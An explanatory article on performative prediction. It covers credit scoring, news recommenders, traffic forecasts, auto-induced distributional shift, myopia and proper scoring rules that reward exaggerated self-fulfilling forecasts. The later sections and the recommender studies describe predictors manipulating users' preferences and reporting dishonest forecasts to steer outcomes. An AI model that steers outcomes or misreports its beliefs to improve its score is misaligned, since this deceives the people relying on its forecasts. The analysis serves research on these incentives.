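# Can a predictor trained only on prediction loss shift the distribution it is trained on?

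## What does it mean for a predictor to change its own data?

A predictor takes a description of a case and outputs a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or which word comes next in a sentence. In machine learning, engineers build predictors by fitting them to past examples, each of which pairs features (such as a borrower's income and payment history) with a known outcome (repaid or defaulted).

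Prediction loss is a number that measures how far a prediction was from what happened, and training adjusts the predictor to make this number small. Under squared error, a common choice of loss, a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The predictor is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average loss on a batch of examples. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

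Low loss on old examples is useful only if new cases resemble them. Standard theory ensures this by assuming that all examples, old and new, are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, D (abbreviated i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). Independence means that no example affects any other. A fixed distribution means that the mix of cases, and the probability of each outcome given the features, stay the same before and after anyone uses the predictor. The goal of training is then to find the θ that minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where ℓ is the loss and Z is a pair of features and outcome drawn from D, which does not depend on θ.

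### Credit scoring and the fixed distribution

That last condition fails once people act on the predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank whose model estimates that a loan applicant has an elevated risk of default. The bank responds by charging a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and raises the applicant's risk further. The bank records the outcome, so it trains the next version of the model on data that contain the effects of the last one.

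*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) also notes that customers in the same example may learn what the model responds to and change their payment patterns to suit it, which spoils the correlations in the historical data. The paper considers this a harder problem than the interest-rate effect, which the bank could in principle deal with by predicting default risk separately for each rate it might charge.

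A randomised trial in Mexico suggests that the effect of interest rates on default is real but modest, at least in that market. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) followed 144,000 cardholders for 26 months after a bank had randomly assigned them annual rates between 15% and 45%. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, against a base rate of 19%. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect among the newest borrowers, and losing a job raised default about seven times as much as the 30-point difference in rates did. A lender in that market would therefore be wrong to blame most of its defaults on its own pricing. The trial did not test the whole loop, because rates were assigned at random rather than by a score. Amiyatosh Purnanandam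 and Alexander Wirth, of the University of Michigan, came closer to testing it with data from an online lending marketplace, where a regulatory change in March 2020 altered credit ratings independently of borrowers' finances. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* reports their finding that the rating affects default even where the underlying record has not changed.

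Credit is one of many examples. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, summarizes the general point as "The model moves the data" and lists election polls, epidemiological forecasts, online recommendations, traffic estimates and chatbots among the predictions that people react to. The reaction can make a prediction look right or make it wrong. Users click on what a recommender ranks highly, which makes the ranking look right. When a navigation service recommends a fast route, drivers crowd onto it and slow it down.

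### From public forecasts to the distribution map

Economists recognized this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave a formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon studied the same question for election forecasts that year. Their answer rests on a short mathematical argument, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) present in its simplest form in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. The outcome is scaled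 to lie between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction ŷ. R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so if R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals prediction. A prediction where they meet, called a fixed point, is accurate even after it has affected the outcome.

This shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. To compute the fixed point, the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that forecasters may never learn R. In richer models, a correct forecast may not even exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless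 it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Machine learning grew up without this literature, on the fixed-distribution assumption. The work that brought the two together appeared in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues named the subject "performative prediction". The adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something in the world, as the words "I apologize" make an apology. Their central device is the distribution map, a function D that gives, for each deployed model, the data distribution that results from deploying it. Where ordinary theory has a single D, there is now a D(θ) for every θ. The natural measure of a model's quality becomes its performative risk, the expected loss on the data that the model itself induces:

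PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is a draw from D(θ).

The symbol θ now appears in both the loss and the distribution, so changing the model changes both its errors on any given data and the data itself. In its basic form, the map always gives the same distribution for the same model, whatever the bank deployed before it. Later researchers have relaxed this assumption.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The term μX is the coin's existing bias, and εθX is the bias the prediction adds. The model's forecast of heads is 1/2 + θX. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Without a model, a coin with X = +1 lands heads 70% of the time, so training on old tosses gives θ = 0.2 and an expected squared error of 0.21. After deployment, the same coin lands heads 72% of the time. The 70% forecast is now slightly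 too low, but the expected squared error falls to 0.202 because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reach a low performative risk. In learning, the model fits the current data well. In steering, its deployment moves the data to a distribution on which its loss is smaller. In the coin example, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the model's loss on the old tosses from 0.21 to 0.2125, but reduces its loss on the tosses that follow its own deployment from 0.202 to 0.200. The model now forecasts 75% heads for a coin that lands heads 72.5% of the time. This forecast is less accurate, but the loss is lower because the coin has become more predictable. Whether a training procedure would ever find this change is a separate question, since the old tosses don't show that it lowers the loss after deployment.

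### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the same phenomenon from an AI safety perspective in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. "Input data" here means everything that reaches the learner, including outcomes.

The shift takes two forms. Covariate shift changes who or what appears as input. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, so a system recommending its articles ends up with a different readership. Concept shift changes how outcomes depend on the same inputs. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes people more likely to believe it later, and presumably the same readers also become more likely to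 click on similar stories. The bank's loop can produce both forms. A higher rate changes a given applicant's odds of default, which is concept shift, and customers who adjust their payment patterns change the features the bank sees, which is covariate shift.

Many distributional shifts have nothing to do with the learner. Krueger and colleagues imagine a crash-prediction algorithm that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy. The snow would have fallen anyway, so this shift is not ADS. A shift counts as ADS only if it would not have happened without the learner.

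Applying that test to real data is harder because the two kinds of shift usually occur together. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data at time t as a mixture, (1 − α)D(θ) + αP. Here D(θ) is the response to the deployed model, and P is a distribution that drifts for outside reasons. The weight on P, α, may also change from one round to the next. For example, when a lender's defaults rise during a recession, the lender cannot tell from the rise alone how much of it was caused by its own interest rates.

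ADS is not bad in itself. When an alarm warns of an imminent collision and the driver brakes in time, the warning prevents the crash it predicted, as intended. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar case in United States school districts, where a model flags students who seem unlikely to graduate and schools then spend resources on helping them. This shift is welcome, but it makes the model harder to assess later. If the help works, the flagged students graduate and the warnings look like errors. An engineer who retrained the collision alarm on its own record, without allowing for the braking, could end up with an alarm that stays silent when it is needed.

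Krueger and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the designer's goal. The alarm's makers wanted fewer collisions, whereas the makers of a news recommender wanted better predictions of what existing readers like. A recommender that scores well because its readers have become more predictable has not achieved that goal.

### Causing a shift, being rewarded for it, aiming at it

A predictor causes a shift if the data would have been different without its outputs. The lender's model can do this even if nothing in its training is directed at the shift. Two further claims need separate evidence. The first is that training rewards the predictor for the shift, meaning that the training signal favours certain outputs because of how they affect later data. The second is that the predictor aims at the shift, meaning that its computation after training is organised to bring the shift about.

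The first claim can hold without the second, as in the coin example. Deployment lowered the loss from 0.21 to 0.202, so the model benefited from its influence. But training had set θ = 0.2 using only the old tosses, so that benefit did not affect the choice.

Much of the debate concerns myopic predictors, whose training objective counts only the loss on the current prediction, not on later ones. Abram Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019) distinguishes myopia, a property of the objective, from the i.i.d. assumption about the data, which is easy to confuse with it. If no output affects later examples, a far-sighted learner has no reason to behave differently from a myopic one, so myopia starts to matter when the i.i.d. assumption fails. A myopic objective does not reward a worse forecast today that makes tomorrow's cases easier to predict. As Demski points out, it can still reward a forecast that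 immediately makes itself true, because that lowers the loss on the current prediction.

Krueger and colleagues provide terms for describing the incentives involved in the reward question. They illustrate these terms with a news recommender whose performance is measured by how accurately it predicts clicks.

| An incentive is | Meaning | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| present | The behaviour would improve performance. | Some types of reader are easier to predict, so driving the others away would raise accuracy. |
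| hidden | The learning algorithm would not come to act on the incentive, even with ample capacity and training. | A myopic algorithm gets no signal about how its choices affect who comes back. |
| revealed | The learning algorithm would come to act on it, at higher than chance levels. | An outer loop, a second selection process that copies the most accurate of several recommenders, does pick up that signal. |
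| pursued | The learner actually performs the behaviour. | The recommendations drive the less predictable readers away. |

An incentive can be hidden without being removed. In ordinary machine learning, a model would score better if it could fit itself to its test examples, so engineers keep those examples out of training. The incentive is still there, and a leak would reveal it. Krueger and colleagues worry that incentives for auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) may also be hidden without anyone having noticed, and that a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure could expose them. They built small test environments to look for this.

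A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive. It could be too hard to learn which recommendations drive readers away, or an easier way to improve accuracy could dominate. A learner can also show the behaviour without a revealed incentive, since hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour and readers may leave for incidental reasons. A change in the readership is therefore weak evidence about the training signal, and even weaker evidence about the learner's aims.

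A model's aims do not follow from its training objective either. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from the AI alignment community, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the related point that a training goal designed to be myopic can still produce a model that is not. *Open Problems with Myopia* also says that verifying that a model's internal computation meets some criterion of myopia would be a huge success, but that it is not clear how to do this.

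## How can a predictor with no stake in future inputs still change them?

A predictor can shift its data without aiming to, and without any reward for doing so. Four ordinary steps are enough:

1. Training favours whatever output has the lowest expected loss on the current case.
2. People act on that output, and their actions change something in the world.
3. The change lasts.
4. Later inputs come from the part of the world that changed.

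None of these steps requires the predictor to value or even represent later inputs. Myopia removes a reason to cause shifts, but not the ability to cause them. The output with the lowest loss today still reaches people, and it affects them in the same way whether or not training counted those effects. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and a myopic predictor has neither incentive.

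### A reader and two topics

Suppose a news page shows a reader one article on politics and one on sport each day, and the reader always clicks one. A predictor estimates the probability of each click, and the page puts the more likely topic at the top. At first the reader chooses politics 55% of the time and sport 45%. Training uses logarithmic loss, which is higher when the predictor gave the actual click a lower probability. For an accurate forecast, the expected loss equals the uncertainty of the click, which is 0.99 bits here, compared with 1 bit for even odds and 0 for a certain click.

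Now suppose that each showing at the top closes 1% of the remaining gap between the reader's interest in a topic and full interest. The first showing raises the chance of a politics click from 55% to 55.45%. After n showings the chance is 1 − 0.45 × 0.99ⁿ, or about 84% for n = 100. The uncertainty of the click has then fallen by about a third, to 0.65 bits, which makes the click easier to predict. The loss has no term for future inputs. The page put politics first on each of those 100 days because it was the more accurate guess, and would have done so even if the reader's tastes could never change.

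If the page had instead picked its top story by tossing a coin, the reader's expected interest in politics would have drifted towards 50% under the same 1% rule, reaching about 52% after 100 days. The click would have become no easier to predict, so the predictor did cause the shift.

The 1% figure is invented. Krueger and colleagues built a similar rule into their simulated news service, where a reader's interest in the top article's topic always rises, and they stress that the shift happens there "by construction". It happens even with their baseline recommenders, which use ordinary training with no outer loop. It is less certain how far real readers behave like this. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) derives conditions under which repeated exposure drives a user's interest to an extreme, but notes that experiments on echo chambers and filter bubbles have given conflicting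 results.

In some models, the change comes mostly from how users respond to what they are shown. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes that people who already lean towards an item lean further towards it after seeing it. A recommender can then serve a single user well by identifying which half of the space of possible preferences the user starts in and repeatedly recommending any one item from that half. The user's preferences move towards that item. Keeping them roughly where they started is harder, and the paper's algorithm for doing so requires knowledge of the user's initial preferences and a rich enough range of content to choose from.

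*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short and long horizons. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise simulated users' engagement at each step and another to maximise it over time. The long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences into one narrow region, and the myopic one pushed them the same way, though much less. Judged by the users' original preferences, the items they ended up choosing scored 1.99 with the myopic recommender, −0.08 with the long-horizon one, and 6.21 with a long-horizon one penalised for shifting preferences. Myopia therefore prevented only part of the shift. These recommenders maximised engagement, not accuracy, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement. The result supports the general point about short horizons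 but doesn't show how large the effect is on a real platform.

### Taking away one condition at a time

If the argument is right, the shift should stop when any of the last three steps fails. This is easy to check with the news page.

Suppose first that nobody uses the predictor's forecasts and an editor decides what goes at the top. The reader's interests may still change, but the forecasts don't cause the change. Perdomo and colleagues measure a model's influence on its data by ε, the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the model's parameters. When ε is zero, every model induces the same distribution, and ordinary supervised learning theory applies.

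Next, suppose the output reaches the reader but its effect fades overnight. The reader wakes each morning with the original 55% interest in politics, so day 101 looks like day 1. To matter, the effect only has to last until someone collects the next data. Effects also take very different lengths of time to develop. Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate that traffic settles within hours of a change in route recommendations, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond to a new scoring model. If a predictor were retrained every month, its new data would reflect the full effect on traffic at the first retraining, while the effect on loan applicants would build up over many.

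The change can also last without showing up in the data. If the company collects its next batch of clicks from readers in another town who have never seen the page, the first reader's new interest in politics does not affect later inputs.

A predictor can change the inputs it meets in use without being retrained, but its training distribution changes only if the model is trained again on the new data. Suppose the engineers fit the predictor once and then freeze it. It keeps forecasting 55%, the page keeps showing politics, and the reader changes exactly as before. After 100 days, the frozen predictor's expected loss has fallen from 0.99 to 0.91 bits, because the reader now more often makes the choice it rates as more likely, but its training set hasn't changed. If the engineers then refit it to recent clicks, it learns the new rate of 84%, its loss drops to 0.65 bits, and the training distribution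 has moved. In a system that learns continually from its users, this happens without anyone deciding to retrain the model.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that trains on a fixed dataset. The observed consequences of its answers may enter only a later, larger dataset, used for a separate training run. As they point out, the predictor would therefore gain nothing in the current run by trying to manipulate future data. But its answers can still affect the world, and the larger dataset would then reflect that influence.

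Taking away the predictor's concern for the future, by contrast, changes nothing in the example, because it never had any.

### When the side effect makes prediction harder

The news page might suggest that the loss somehow draws the world towards predictability. Traffic shows that it need not. Suppose two roads lead into a city, and road A is the faster one on 80% of mornings. Which road will be faster is then uncertain by 0.72 bits. A service publishes an accurate forecast each day and recommends A. Drivers change their habits only overnight, so the forecast has no effect on the morning that it is scored on. (A forecast that changes the very outcome being scored raises separate problems, which the next section takes up.)

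As drivers move from B to A, A slows down and B speeds up. Suppose each forecast closes 1% of the gap between A's chance of being faster and even odds. After 100 mornings, A is faster only 61% of the time, and the uncertainty about which is faster has risen to 0.96 bits. The forecasts were as accurate as possible every day, but they made the faster option harder for the service to predict.

Recommending B would have had the opposite effect. It would have crowded B further and made A the faster road on 93% of mornings, leaving only 0.38 bits of uncertainty. But the predictor would have had to publish a worse forecast now to get data that is easier to predict later, and a myopic loss doesn't reward that trade. Some training procedures do lead to such trades, as a later section describes.

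The direction of the side effect therefore depends on how people respond, and training does not optimise it. Readers in the example come to like what they see, so an accurate guess reinforces itself, while drivers move to the road that is forecast to be faster and so remove its advantage. The result may even be good for drivers. Researchers often model app users as drivers who each look for their own fastest route, and ask whether traffic settles into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching. Near that equilibrium the roads take about the same time, so predicting which is faster is nearly as hard as predicting a coin toss.

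Drivers can also overreact to travel information. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) models two roads whose users choose between them based on slightly outdated travel times. Beyond a critical delay, traffic swings between the roads by increasing amounts until the whole system jams. Publishing travel times averaged over a period, instead of the latest figures, can prevent this. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) likewise cites research linking widespread use of navigation apps to lower network efficiency.

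An effect can be systematic even if the predictor isn't optimised to produce it. The news page pushes every reader who slightly prefers politics in the same direction every day. Carroll and colleagues say that myopic recommenders can likewise influence users in "systematically undesirable ways".

### Can a pattern look optimised without a search?

Small pushes in the same direction can add up to something that looks deliberate. Abram Demski and John Maxwell discussed this in an online exchange about an imagined prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell doubted that the machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He argued that gradient descent fits parameters to an existing dataset and is not affected by hypothetical later training on later data. The machine also cannot use its forecast as an input while still computing it.

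He compared it to a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued and realises, just before publishing, that the column would make investors sell. The analyst can look for a column that will still be true after investors have read it, but that search is an extra step beyond ordinary forecasting, and a machine that lacks it would just forecast.

Demski thought there was no sharp line between searching for such a forecast and finding one by accident. He imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do, and who tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. At first the machine predicts the person normally. Its answers make the person's behaviour slightly more regular, it learns the regularities, and its next answers reinforce them. The predictions that work best as suggestions become the most firmly established. The person ends up in a pattern that seems optimised for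 predictability, although the learning algorithm was not searching for one. Demski thought the machine and the person had, in effect, carried out the optimisation together.

Suppose a program learns only how often a person drank tea and coffee in the last batch of data, and each day announces one of the two at random in those proportions. The person drinks tea 99 times in 100 when the program announces tea, and always drinks coffee when it announces coffee. If tea starts at 90% of drinks, its share of the next large batch will be 99% of that, or 89.1%, and each further retraining lowers the share by another hundredth of its current value. Tea falls to about 33% after 100 retrainings and 0.6% after 500. The process settles on coffee, the announcement the person follows slightly more reliably, even though the program never compares how reliably the person follows each one.

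Maxwell later accepted that repeated use could lead to a fixed point, a prediction that stays accurate once people have reacted to it. In his version, the operators keep asking the same question, and each time the machine has fresh data that include its last answer and how people reacted. Its answers keep changing until it inadvertently reaches a fixed point. He noted that two machines without self-awareness could do the same if each received the other's predictions.

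The two positions are compatible because they cover different time spans. Maxwell's original argument holds for a single round of training on data that the model can't affect, where nothing rewards the model for its influence. Demski's example concerns many rounds.

Demski added that a predictor good enough to foresee the whole process might forecast the settled pattern straight away, a complication Maxwell also took up. Part of the search for a fixed point would then happen inside the predictor's computation. This search would still come from forecasting people well and would not require a preference for predictable people.

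### Data that depend on earlier models

In these examples the state of the world carries over from one round to the next. The basic distribution map leaves this out. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, which takes both the current data distribution d and the deployed model θ and returns the next distribution:

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

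One of their examples is a world that responds gradually:

d′ = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

Here D(θ) is the full response to the model, and δ is the fraction of the remaining distance to it that the data covers in each round. With δ = 1, the full response arrives in one round, as in the basic theory. For the reader of the news page, δ = 0.01, and the full response to being shown politics is clicking on it with probability 1. Under this formula, a model can keep shifting its data even if the model itself doesn't change. After n rounds of the same model, (1 − δ)ⁿ of the original distance from the full response remains, so at δ = 0.01 the reader takes about 69 showings to cover half of it.

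People may also respond at different speeds. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, one group of loan applicants reacts to the bank's current model, a second to the previous model, and a third to the one before that. The bank's latest data then mix responses to several models, including some it has already withdrawn.

Under suitable conditions, a fixed model eventually brings the data to a distribution that no longer moves, and repeated retraining settles down too. But memory makes those conditions stricter. Brown and colleagues show this with a forecaster that predicts a single number and, after each round, simply adopts the last outcome as its next forecast, which is the best fit to the latest data under squared error. The next outcome is

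1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (current forecast).

With ε = 0.6 and a starting outcome of 1, the next outcomes are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. Each forecast is too low by more than the one before, and the squared error rises by 44% every round. Without the middle term, which carries the memory, the outcomes would settle at 2.5. Retraining for accuracy on the latest data makes the forecaster less accurate, so this shift, like the one on the roads, raises the loss.

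### When the learner is only one of the causes

Real data also change for outside reasons. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture from the previous section, (1 − α)D(θ) + αP, the learner causes all of the shift when α = 0 and none of it when α = 1. Between these values it causes part of the shift, so the condition that outputs reach the data source can be met to varying degrees.

The feedback loop weakens when a larger share of the data comes from outside the model's influence. Lee and Zrnic study how fast retraining approaches a performatively stable model, one that already best fits the data it induces. For a suitably well-behaved loss, each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most (1 − α)k, where α is the outside share and k depends on how strongly the data respond to the model and on the shape of the loss. If k is 1.2 and the model causes the entire shift, this bound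 doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle. If half of the data come from outside, the factor is 0.6, and each retraining removes at least 40% of the distance. But the stable model itself moves whenever the outside data change. Retraining can follow a slow drift, but when conditions swing quickly it keeps fitting the model to past conditions.

As with the lender in a recession, the two causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose half of the clicks in the news company's dataset come from readers who use the page, and half from readers who have never seen it. After 100 showings, the first group clicks politics 84% of the time. An election has raised the second group's rate from 55% to 70%, and we assume for simplicity that it didn't affect the first group. The overall rate is now 77%, a rise of 22 percentage points. The page caused about 14 of those points and the election caused the rest, but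 an engineer could work that out only by separating the two groups' clicks.

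## What is the best report when the report changes the outcome being scored?

The news page and the traffic service changed their later data, but a myopic loss did not reward their predictions for that effect. When a forecast affects the outcome it is scored on, steering can lower the loss within a single step, so it can benefit a predictor whose objective includes only the current score. In the biased coin example from the first section, the exaggerated forecast of 75% heads has a lower expected loss than 72.2%, the coin's only accurate forecast.

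### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule S(p, i) assigns a score to a forecaster who reports the probabilities p when outcome i happens. S(p, q) is the expected score of the report p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true probabilities, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A loss is a score with its sign reversed.

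Two strictly proper rules are standard:

- The logarithmic rule is S(p, i) = log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.
- The quadratic rule is S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²), where n is the number of possible outcomes.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the negative of the logarithmic score is the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score equals 1 minus twice the squared error, so it ranks forecasts as squared error does.

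Squared error also shows why proper rules normally work. If the forecaster reports p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's inaccuracy. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. A forecaster who cannot affect q can reduce only the first term, and does so by reporting q. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster with influence can accept an increase in one term to reduce the other. The classical theory mostly assumes that the forecaster has no influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that one of the theory's founding papers, from 1956, listed this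 assumption explicitly.

### A forecast worth exaggerating

Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption. They describe the forecaster's influence with a response function f, where f(p) gives the probabilities that the forecaster believes would follow from reporting p. This function is the distribution map restricted to a single forecast. The forecaster knows f, but the people asking for the forecast do not.

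A fixed point is a report p with f(p) = p. The paper uses this as its standard of honesty, because at a fixed point the forecaster believes what it reports. A report is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)), the expected score with the report's own effect included.

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance that a concert will sell out, and fans buy more readily if they expect it to. Let the chance be f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The honest report solves p = 0.56 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.70. To find the report with the best quadratic score, substitute q = 0.56 + 0.2p into the expected squared error. The result is

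0.6p² − 0.92p + 0.56,

which is lowest where 1.2p = 0.92, at p ≈ 0.767. The true chance is then 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.767 ≈ 0.713.

| Report | True chance | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected squared error | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 (honest) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.580 |
| 0.767 (best-scoring) | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 | 0.585 |

Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate, which worsens the expected score by 0.0028. But it also makes the outcome more certain, which improves the score by 0.0055, so the forecaster does better overall. The calculation doesn't include any later concerts. The logarithmic rule creates a weaker incentive to exaggerate. Its best report is about 75.2%, which gives the concert a 71.0% chance of selling out.

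An outsider who looked at enough similar concerts could notice that the forecasts run too high. Showing that a report scores best is much harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking a model for performative stability requires only the data it induces, whereas checking for optimality requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would induce. For single forecasts under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

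### Why honest reports almost never score best

Any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic rule, can reward a dishonest report. Proposition 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that for any such rule, and any honest report that gives every outcome some chance, there is a response function under which that report is the only fixed point but a different report scores higher.

The proof uses G(p) = S(p, p), the expected score of an honest report. For every strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex (it curves upwards), so any report in the interior has a neighbour with a higher honest score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which proposes scoring two predictors together, relies on the same fact when it says that proper rules reward making outcomes more extreme.

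If every forecast fulfils itself, so that f(p) = p, then every report is honest and the forecaster can pick one with a high G. If the true chance is instead the forecast shifted very slightly towards 70%, only a report of 70% is honest, but the scores hardly change, so a more extreme report still scores higher. With f(p) = 0.07 + 0.9p, for example, a report of 100% leads to a true chance of 97% and a quadratic score of 0.94, against 0.58 for the honest 70%. This happens without runaway feedback, since any change in the forecast changes the true chance by only 90% as much.

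Theorem 2 shows that if f is drawn at random from a suitable family of twice continuously differentiable functions, then with probability 1 no interior report is both honest and performatively optimal. The value of f at each report and its rate of change in each direction must have a joint probability density below some fixed limit, so that the draw does not concentrate on any particular value or slope. The scoring rule must also be twice differentiable.

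In the concert example, raising the report from 70% to 71% adds 0.00006 of inaccuracy but removes 0.0008 of uncertainty. For small departures from honesty, inaccuracy grows with the square of the departure, while uncertainty falls in direct proportion to it. A small exaggeration therefore improves the expected score unless the proportional effect on uncertainty is zero. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, that requires f to be flat at the honest report, or the honest report to be exactly 50%.

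The theorem is narrower than "almost never" suggests. It rules out exact equality but doesn't give the size of the departure, and it doesn't cover reports that give some outcome zero probability. It also assumes that the forecast affects the outcome. If there is a positive probability that the forecast has no effect, meaning f is constant, the density condition fails, and honesty is optimal whenever f is in fact constant.

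### How wrong the best report can be

Theorem 3 limits the inaccuracy of a performatively optimal report, provided that f and G are smooth enough:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f × L_G / γ.

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities. L_f, the Lipschitz constant of f, is the most that the true probabilities can move per unit of change in the report. L_G is the steepest slope of G, which measures the reward for making the outcome more predictable. γ is the smallest curvature of G, which sets the penalty for misreporting.

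For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, a sharper bound holds. The stated chance of the event can be wrong by at most L_f times the stated chance's distance from 50%. The concert forecast meets this limit exactly, since 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053. Across all possible reports, the error can reach half of L_f under the quadratic rule, but only about 0.22 times L_f under the logarithmic rule. If L_f is 0.2, those limits are 10 and 4.5 percentage points. The quadratic rule reaches its limit when the honest report would be 87.5%. The best-scoring report is then 100%, even though the event fails to happen one time in ten. The logarithmic rule never favors a report of 100% for such an event, because the penalty is infinite if the event then fails to happen.

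Theorem 4 instead bounds the distance from the best-scoring report to the honest one. When L_f is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and this distance is at most the limit from Theorem 3 divided by 1 − L_f. For the concert, the bound is 0.053 / 0.8, or about 0.067, which matches the gap between the best-scoring report of 76.7% and the honest report of 70%.

As L_f approaches 1, this limit becomes useless, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no better one exists. Their example is a response function whose only fixed point is 80%. Below that point, the true chance rises by 0.97 points for each point the report rises. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best to report 0%, and the event then happens 2.4% of the time. The forecast is off by only 2.4 points, but the event would have happened 80% of the time if the forecaster had reported 80%. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence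 that a forecaster has not steered the outcome.

### Can a different scoring rule remove the incentive?

With two outcomes, for any L_f and any tolerance above zero, some proper rule keeps the best report's inaccuracy within that tolerance (Theorem 5). The construction makes G grow in proportion to e^(Kp), where p is the probability of the first outcome and K is a constant. The reward for steering then grows exponentially with p, but the penalty for misreporting is always K times as large, so the inaccuracy is at most L_f / K. In the concert example, K = 10 brings the best report down to 72.5%, for a true chance of 70.5%. K = 20 brings it down to 71.25%, for a true chance of 70.25%.

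The drawback is that the rule penalizes errors in some forecasts far more than in others. With K = 20, a given misreport loses about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Halving the remaining inaccuracy takes K = 40, which raises the ratio to about 485 million. Theorem 6 shows that under any proper rule that guarantees a small inaccuracy for a given L_f, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows at least exponentially as the permitted inaccuracy shrinks, even for chances between 25% and 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained this way might become much worse at forecasting wherever the penalties are small.

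This repair has drawbacks, and it fails when there are three or more outcomes. Theorem 7 shows that for any given amount of possible influence, there is a level of inaccuracy that no proper scoring rule is guaranteed to avoid. When influence is weak, that level is at least proportional to L_f.

The geometry partly explains why. With two outcomes, reports lie on a line, and the rule only has to make penalties grow faster than rewards along it. With three, reports fill a triangle, and a forecaster can also move along a curve of reports that would all have the same honest score. If the public responds to these moves by making the outcome more predictable, the rule has to penalise them heavily too. The curves would then have to bend so sharply that each one fitted inside a tiny region, which is impossible for a convex G over the whole triangle. A language model chooses among thousands of possible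 next words, so the two-outcome case does not cover it.

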